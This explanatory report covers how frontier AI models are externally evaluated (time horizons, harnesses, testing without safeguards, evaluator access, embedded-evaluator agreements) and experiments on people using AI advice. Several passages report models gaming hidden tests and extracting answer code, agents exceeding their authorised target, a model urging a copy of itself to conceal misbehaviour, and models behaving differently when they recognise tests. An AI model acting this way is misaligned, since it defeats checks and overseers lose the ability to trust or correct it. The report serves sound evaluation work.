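A 50% chance of success is too low for most teams, and the length of task a model can handle shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. If each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success, a model with a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.8 hours and a 99% horizon of under seven minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because measuring those would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

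The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so an agent doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team that knows which of its tasks belong to each group can do much better than the average suggests.

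The human times come from contractors who had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could finish in two hours. An engineer who knows the code might need far less time. The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it.

Even without cheating, the estimates are rough. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

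### Why one model got three scores

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

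| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, so a few disputed runs on them can change it a lot. Suppose a model makes 20 runs on tasks of 8 to 16 hours. It cheats in 8, and of the other 12 it completes 6 and fails 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. At 30%, the fitted curve has probably fallen below 50% before 8 hours. At 70%, it reaches 50% somewhere beyond 16 hours, where METR considers its current tasks unreliable and the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

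None of these rules is clearly right. Scoring a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it could not cheat. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

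METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but less independent than one based on METR's own measurements.

A software team may learn more from how often a coding agent cheats in an evaluation than from its time horizon, because an agent that games hidden tests there may also game the team's own tests. Passing those tests would then be weak evidence that the code works. METR cautions that the cheating rate also depends on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so the team's rate could be higher or lower.

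### The same model with different software around it

A model needs a harness, the software that passes it information, stores what it has done so far and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the choice of harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses.

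With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations so that they fit in its context window.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
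| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as wide at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on OpenAI's adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for maximum effort.

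ARC Prize treats both results as valid. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it allows a fair comparison. The adapter measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can mislead readers. TNW reports that many outlets, itself included, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that GPT-5.6 Sol also gained from the same features. With them, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past level one.

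A buyer therefore has to ask whether the evaluator tested the same configuration that is for sale. The configuration includes the model version, the effort setting, the harness, the tools the agent can use and the computing limit for each task, and a change to any of these can change the result. A hospital that reaches Astra through its records software, or a ministry that routes every request through its own secure gateway, may not get the features that produced the 99.9%.

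Even in the right configuration, a near-perfect score on these games is weak evidence that a model can do office or field work. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### Testing with the safeguards off

The tested model may also differ from the public one in its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that stop an agent from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. Evaluators want this version because a refusal would hide what the model can do, and because attackers may find a way around the safeguards, but a customer wants to know what the product does with them on.

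Readers can easily confuse a model's test results with those of the product, which adds safeguards. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The 48% does not describe the GPT-5.6 that customers use, which OpenAI says launched with its strongest safeguards to date. Unless Astra also ran without safeguards, the difference cannot be attributed to the model alone. Readers also need to know how many trials produced the 0%, because by the 3/n rule even 100 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

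Results from an unrestricted model overstate both the danger of the public version, if its safeguards work, and its usefulness for any job those safeguards block. A company that wants a model to look for weaknesses in its own network should test that job on the version it can buy.

### What each level of access can reveal

Evaluators differ in how much of a system the supplier lets them see. The table runs roughly from the least access to the most.

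| Access | What the tester gets | What it can reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Inputs and outputs | Performance on chosen cases | Cannot show that a failure never occurs |
| Reasoning traces | The model's written working | Cheating, or signs that the model has noticed a test | The written working may not be what produced the answer |
| Internals | Weights (the numbers training sets), activity inside the model, further training | Hidden abilities and inputs that trigger rare failures | Methods are immature for large models |
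| Development records | Training data, code, internal test results | Shortcuts, unrepresentative data, test questions in the training data | The supplier may choose which records to share |
| Staff inside the company | Employees, internal systems, models still in training | Whether monitoring works and how the company handles incidents | The supplier sets the terms |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that serious audits need access to a model's internals and development records as well as queries, mainly because a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. A customer also cannot tell from queries whether a behaviour,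 such as a refusal, comes from the model or from a separate filter that the supplier could change overnight.

Testers with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, rather than finding them by trial and error. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. Casper and colleagues cite research in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

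Casper and colleagues give an example of how access to a model's internals can support a stronger conclusion. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With queries alone, the auditor can collect many conversations in which it does not. An auditor with access to the internals can also train a simple program to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the program fails, the model is much less likely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

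Development records help testers decide where to look. For instance, if a supplier trained a system on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, testers know which biases to check for. METR received this kind of evidence for a review of an Anthropic risk report, from existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR noted that it relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see, including a survey of how Anthropic's staff use its models, so readers have to trust METR on those points.

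*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which lets an evaluator query a system but not inspect its internals, is the minimum for an informative audit. It also argues that this access works on any kind of system, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. A hospital that wants to know how often an alarm is right on its usual patients needs only queries and known outcomes, but an evaluator who wants to rule out a rare or deliberately hidden failure needs more.

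### Why suppliers limit access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping information private. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. AI companies also fear that evaluators could take secrets to a rival, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time.

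These concerns are legitimate, since someone who stole a model could use it to do harm. But Casper and colleagues add that suppliers also have a self-interested motive for limiting access, because deeper testing might expose poor performance or poor risk management and lead to reputational damage or lawsuits. They also argue that suppliers can control the risk of leaks. Testers can run their analyses on the supplier's computers without being able to copy the model, or work in a secure room on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Financial auditors already handle secrets under contract. They suggest that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

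### When a model recognises the test

A test supports a conclusion about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Unlike a sepsis alarm, a frontier model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Evaluators can underestimate a model's failure rate if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test cases as tests and always behaves well in those. If 300 tests produce no failures, only the 30 it did not recognise are evidence of how it behaves in real use. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on its failure rate is then about 10%, not 1%. Evaluators rarely know what share of tests the model recognised, so they cannot make this correction with any confidence.

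There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested matters, although much of it is qualitative. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI shared incidents, including some in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Apollo Research is an evaluator that studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. That work also found that, as training progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over what the user asked for.

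METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents, so METR reasoned that the monitoring would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. But a later model that misbehaves much less could be more worrying, because it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot show whether this has happened, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

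A team that relies on an AI system can test it on real tasks through the usual software, with nothing to mark them as a test. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, which is another reason to value local validation, although the model may still detect that a task resembles an exercise.

### What happened to the pledges of September 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. That month, leading AI companies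 also agreed in a voluntary White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The right to publish soon became the main dispute. The Indian Express, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

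Anthropic has since gone further, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the models' design because evaluators may also work for other companies.

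Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish. The consultancy Accenture is a partner through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two already run a joint business group, and mentions an open letter from evaluators opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. A firm that profits from selling a model has a reason to evaluate it leniently, even if its testers are honest.

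OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine:

- Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and will assess the company's monitoring.
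- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models do what they should.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's access to OpenAI is partial. Its team of six will spend four months there and publish two reports. Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), says OpenAI may redact confidential information but not findings it merely dislikes. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of Altman's pledge.

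Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, makes a similar criticism in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Head Topics. She objects that the scopes are narrow, that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

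OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes that account.

The companies therefore still choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms, and the White House accord does not require them to do otherwise. Laws can require more. Casper and colleagues point to New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools, and to US financial law, which sets standards for auditors and restricts their conflicts of interest. For frontier models, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources,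 or if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions.

### What a team without access can use

A hospital or software firm will never have six people inside OpenAI, but it can use evaluations published by groups that do. These are most useful for ruling systems out and for deciding what to check. If a model performs poorly on tasks like the team's own, even in a favorable configuration, a local trial may not be worth the effort. If an evaluation reports cheating or agents exceeding their authority, the team can check for the same failure. Scores from the same harness can also help the team choose between two models.

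Before relying on a result, the team should find out who paid for the evaluation, what the evaluator could not see, and whether the supplier could block publication. METR, which is unusually clear about this, says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR tells the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

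Published scores don't measure how often the system fails on the team's own work. To estimate that, a software team could take 40 completed jobs from its records and have the agent redo them with the same version, settings, tools and permissions it will have in daily use. If the agent succeeds on 30, its true success rate on such jobs is probably between about 60% and 86%. Running each job several times shows which ones the agent handles consistently, but does little to narrow that range.

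The acceptance tests should be stored where the agent cannot read or change them, and an engineer should read a sample of the finished code. The team should record separately any runs in which the agent cheated, then calculate the success rate three times, counting those runs as failures, counting them as successes, and leaving them out. If the three rates are far apart, the team does not yet know how well the agent does the job.

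The team may also want to include a few jobs it knows are impossible, such as a repair that depends on a missing file. The agent should report that the job cannot be done. If it claims success or looks for the file on a server outside its instructions, the team has a reason to limit its permissions before giving it real work.

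## Experiments on how people and groups use AI advice

Outside evaluations measure what an AI system does by itself, not whether people make better decisions with its advice. Researchers study that mostly in online experiments with paid volunteers.

Many of these experiments use the judge-advisor system, a design from older research on human advice. A participant, the judge, answers first, sees the AI's recommendation and then gives a final answer. Researchers need both answers to calculate the switching and resisting rates. When experiments show the advice along with the case instead, researchers can only measure how often participants agree with right and wrong recommendations, and compare participants with people who saw no advice.

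The AI in these experiments is usually wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, because researchers need enough bad advice to see how people handle it. Participants also have little at stake and usually work alone.

### Combinations that lose to their better half

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of over 300 effect sizes from more than 100 experiments. It compared each human-AI combination with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which would place it at about the 41st percentile of results from the better of the two alone.

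The average combines gains and losses. When people outperformed the AI, they did better with its advice than alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task can recognise some of the AI's mistakes, while people who are worse at it than the AI often cannot tell which of its answers to reject. The meta-analysis also found losses when the task was to make a decision, and better results when it was to create something, such as a text.

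This is a demanding comparison. A hospital that would never let an alarm prescribe antibiotics wants to know whether nurses do better with the alarm than without it. People usually do perform better with AI advice than without it.

Later results fit the same pattern. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Both groups received advice from GPT-4, which was right in 80% of the cases.

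| What participants saw | Tutors correct | Prolific participants correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Verdict with written reasoning | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| Verdict with both | 72.9% | 76.8% |

Neither group reached 80%, which anyone could have scored by accepting every verdict. The tutors gained less because they more often overrode correct advice. This may reflect misplaced professional pride, but the study provides little evidence about deep expertise, because the tutors had an average age of 22 and did no better than the other participants without the AI. The "right" answers came from two senior tutors and a learning scientist who settled their disagreements, so some of the overrides may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

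### Groups compared with individuals

Most teams discuss at least their important decisions, but few experiments have studied how groups use AI advice. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared groups with individuals on predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups overturned a wrong recommendation, they were more confident than individuals who did the same. Their decisions were also fairer by one measure, accuracy equality, because their accuracy differed less between different kinds of defendant. Groups were more willing than individuals to credit the AI for correct decisions.

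Groups could rely more on the AI than individuals do, even if none of their members trusted it more. Suppose that each of three people would follow a right recommendation 80% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, and that they decide by majority vote. The group would then follow right recommendations 90% of the time and wrong ones 65% of the time, because majority voting amplifies the members' existing tendency to follow the AI.

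Discussion can do much better than a vote if the person who spots the error can prove it. In the same example, each member has a 40% chance of rejecting a wrong recommendation, so at least one of the three does so in 78% of cases. If that person always persuades the others, the group rejects 78% of the AI's errors. Under majority vote it rejects 35%, less than the 40% that one person working alone would reject.

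Psychologists call a problem demonstrable when someone who has the right answer can convince the rest of the group of it. A planner who notices that a system has placed a bridge on the wrong river can show the others the map. A nurse who feels that a patient looks worse than his score has no such evidence, so a chair who wants her view has to ask for it.

The calculation assumes that the three people react independently, which a meeting can easily prevent. If everyone reads the AI's output beforehand and the senior member endorses it first, the others' agreement adds almost no evidence, though it can still make the whole group more confident. A team can guard against this by having members write down their judgements before they see the output or hear each other.

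In Natali et al. (2026), group members first decide alone. Some groups then deliberate before consulting the AI, while others consult it before deliberating. Which order is better is an open question. Natali et al. describe their study as the first of its kind to assess how far an AI misleads deliberating groups and how far those groups reject it.

Another idea is to appoint a critic. Chiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave groups a language model that argued against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's view. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helps groups rely on the AI more appropriately. A human critic might work as well, but a junior officer may find it awkward to repeatedly contradict a system that a general prefers.

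Few experiments test real teams. *Competent but Rigid* (2023) noted that far fewer studies examine AI with groups than with individuals, and Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, in *When in Doubt!*, write that how peers decide together with AI is not well understood. Strangers who meet for one session have no hierarchy to defer to and don't know who has been right before, so an experiment on them leaves out much of what settles disagreements on a ward or in a headquarters.

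### Second opinions from a colleague

Showing a decision-maker one colleague's answer beside the AI's takes less time than holding a meeting. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments that tried this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In the first, 428 workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. One group saw only the AI's answers. Three other groups also saw answers from peers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

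A peer's answer made people less likely to follow the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. Overreliance (following the AI when it was wrong) fell by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations, depending on how often the peers disagreed with the AI. Underreliance (not following the AI when it was right) rose by less, for example by 0.14 with the peers who agreed most. Accuracy did not change significantly, although people took longer and felt more confident about the decisions they got right.

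A small rise in underreliance can cancel a large fall in overreliance because the AI gives more right answers than wrong ones. With 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, people who follow the wrong answers 12 percentage points less often but reject the right ones 4 points more often make the same number of correct decisions as before. This trade-off gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI is right 95% of the time, general scepticism improves accuracy only when overreliance falls by more than 19 times the rise in underreliance. A team may still accept the trade-off if following a wrong recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as it can when the recommendation is to fire a missile.

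The peers who disagreed with the AI most had the largest effect on overreliance, even though their advice was poor. If an AI is right on 15 of 20 reviews, a peer who agrees with it on only 6 can be right on at most 11. Participants seem to have reacted more to the disagreement than to the quality of the advice.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, it made little difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a peer or from another AI. In the third, 336 people could choose whether to request a second opinion. Those who requested at least one followed fewer of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its right answers, but only if the peers mostly agreed with the AI. This is promising because people may ask for help mainly when they have a reason to doubt. However, the evidence is weaker than in the first two experiments, since the people who chose to ask may differ from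 those who didn't.

These participants differed greatly from a professional team. Their median time for the whole first experiment was 176 seconds, or under nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. Few people can read that fast, so the results may describe how people combine two recommendations without examining the case. That happens in busy offices, but it is a poor model of a doctor's second opinion.

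### Advice from several AIs

A team can also consult several AI systems and see whether they agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 online workers in Japan. In the main study, 260 of them each judged 50 cases with advice from one, three or five AIs. Some predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, others whether a defendant would reoffend, and others whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. The AIs were simple statistical models that each got exactly 70% of the cases right, and a language model wrote explanations of their predictions. Before seeing advice, participants were right 64% of the time.

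Three AIs helped a little more than one. Accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs helped no more than three on any task.

Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect on what people did than their number. These are the results with three AIs:

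| Task | Switched to the AIs' answer: all agreed / one dissented | Kept a right answer against wrong AIs: all agreed / one dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% / 44% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% / 28% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 63% / 35% | 32% / 65% |

When one AI disagreed with the others, people were roughly two or three times as likely to keep a right answer, but they were also less likely to follow good advice. On the income task, they switched to the AIs' correct majority answer 90% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 46% of the time when they were not. With five AIs, advice split four to one still improved people's accuracy on every task, but advice split three to two did not improve it significantly.

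Unanimous advice from several AIs is stronger evidence when the AIs don't make the same mistakes. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they all agree in 37% of cases and are right in 93% of those. If they share every mistake, they always agree and are right only 70% of the time. A user who sees three matching answers can't tell from the display which situation applies. The AIs in this experiment had learned from the same 500 examples, so they probably shared some mistakes but not all. A software team that puts a question to three products built on one underlying model may learn no more from three matching answers than from one.

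Some participants described the majority as pressure, and others treated it as a statistical signal. In a second study, with 88 new participants, making the AIs sound more human did not increase conformity on average. The participants were attentive, spending about 50 minutes on the tasks, but they were Japanese workers guessing Americans' incomes from about 1994, which was unfamiliar to them. A professional who knows the field might resist a unanimous panel more often.

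### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlapping evidence also matters when one person consults one AI. Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as independent, which counts the shared part twice. A doctor makes this mistake if she orders antibiotics and then takes the first Epic alarm as confirmation, even though the alarm was based partly on her order.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model this for decisions with two possible answers. They treat evidence as a collection of cues, some known to the person, some to the AI and some to both. Each party sums its cues into a log-likelihood ratio, a number whose sign shows which answer the evidence favours and whose size shows how strongly. The person then adds the two:

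combined evidence = (weight on own evidence × own evidence) + (weight on AI × AI's evidence)

She chooses the answer that the total favours. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that she already has. An ideal decision-maker adjusts her weights to the overlap, while someone with complete correlation neglect ignores it.

Suppose a worker is right 76.0% of the time alone, a weaker AI is right 69.1% of the time, and she already has 90% of the AI's cues. If she gives its evidence the same weight as her own, her accuracy in the model falls to 75.3%. If she gives it a quarter of that weight, her accuracy rises to 76.1%. In the theory, relying less on the AI is sometimes better because discounting its evidence partly makes up for counting the shared cues twice. For someone who gives the AI full weight and ignores overlap, the advice can reduce accuracy only if the overlap exceeds one half and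 the AI is weak enough.

Kong and colleagues analysed data from the opposite situation. In ChatBench, an earlier experiment on Mechanical Turk, people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 people, whose accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI, yet they gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the ideal weight.

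GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the people it advised. When the two disagreed, people followed GPT-4o about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a better rule, which followed it about 92% of the time and raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below the 88.4% they would have reached by accepting every answer.

The data do not show that correlation neglect caused the losses. The analysis rejects complete neglect but cannot establish how aware people were of the overlap. The overlap was also small, at an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. People mainly trusted GPT-4o too little.

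The 92% figure is not a suitable target for teams. The simulated rule used the AI's success rate on each question over up to 50 attempts, information that a person facing a new question does not have. A similar rule for Llama did 1.4 percentage points worse than people did. Kong and colleagues suggest that people could read the weaker model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. A team can find its own figure by recording disagreements between people and the AI during local validation and counting how often each was right, separately for each kind of task.

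An AI is most useful to a team when it brings evidence that the team lacks, so a buyer choosing between two equally accurate systems should prefer the one whose evidence overlaps less with what the buyer's staff already know. In ChatBench, this overlap was about 20% in maths, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

### Letting a rule assign the cases

An organisation can have software decide which cases go to a person and which to the AI, instead of showing people every recommendation. For example, online platforms often have a model remove obviously prohibited posts and human moderators handle the ambiguous ones.

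In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what information a rule needs to divide cases between a person and an AI. The ideal rule sends a case to the person if her chance of being right is greater than the AI's confidence in its best answer. The software therefore needs an estimate of her accuracy that is correct, on average, within every group of cases it distinguishes. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rule makes the fewest possible errors only if those groups are fine enough to separate the cases where she is more accurate from those where the AI is, so one overall accuracy figure for each is not enough.

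The requirement becomes harder to meet as the person's expertise grows. If she is better than the AI only on certain rare combinations of symptoms, the software has to recognise the same combinations. Software that can do this may already contain so much of her knowledge that her judgement adds little. If she uses information that the software never receives, refining the software cannot meet the requirement.

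Suppose an AI is right on 80% of one kind of case. A nurse is right on 95% of them when she has spoken to the patient's family, which happens half the time, and on 55% when she has not. Software that assigns cases using only her average of 75% will send them all to the AI, and 80% of the decisions will be right. If the nurse instead handled the cases where she had spoken to the family and the AI handled the rest, 87.5% would be right, but the software has no information about which cases those are.

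The nurse has information the software does not, so one fix is to let her claim cases. But she then has to judge correctly when she knows better than the AI, which was the original difficulty. The result is a mathematical proof, and Nalisnick and colleagues' own experiments use stored human image labels and simulated people rather than working teams. The practical lesson is still firm. Before automating the assignment of cases, a team should ask what its staff know that the software does not receive.

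### Explanations

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people check the AI's answer. In their maze example, an AI says that a path exists and draws it, so a person can check in seconds whether the line crosses a wall. Suppliers often offer explanations to correct misplaced trust, but most explanations only show which features influenced the AI. If a program marks the words that made it call a review negative, the reader learns how it reached its verdict but not whether the verdict is right.

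Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies on whether people given an AI's explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of them, including one on sepsis treatment, the explanations did not let people check the AI's recommendation, and they did not do better than both. In five, the explanations did allow checking, and people did better. In the other three, people with explanations also did better, but recommendations with simple confidence scores had worked too. The pattern is striking, although Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed checking after the results were known.

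An experiment on tutors by Chen and colleagues shows how an explanation can do harm. When the AI was wrong, tutors who saw only its verdict made the same mistake 66% of the time, compared with 75% for tutors who also saw its written reasoning. Tutors without AI made the mistake in 52% of such cases, so the AI did not cause all of these errors. The written reasoning also increased the time spent on each case from about 6 to 10 seconds, without a significant gain in accuracy.

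A team that relies on an AI system should therefore ask the supplier for explanations that staff can check against something outside the system, such as the laboratory result behind a score or the image behind a suggested location. A fluent written explanation may only make the system's errors more persuasive.

### Displayed uncertainty

An AI system can also display a measure of its uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 Prolific participants answer eight difficult medical questions with a language model that answered four of them correctly. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the argument, or shading over individual words.

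None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them. Shading individual words did raise agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%. But agreement rose by almost six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

Showing people a score for each step of the argument made them check less. The estimated share who clicked on a source fell from 56% to 32%, and the share who searched the web from 34% to 25%. People may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. That would be reasonable if the scores were reliable, but language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately left this flaw in the scores.

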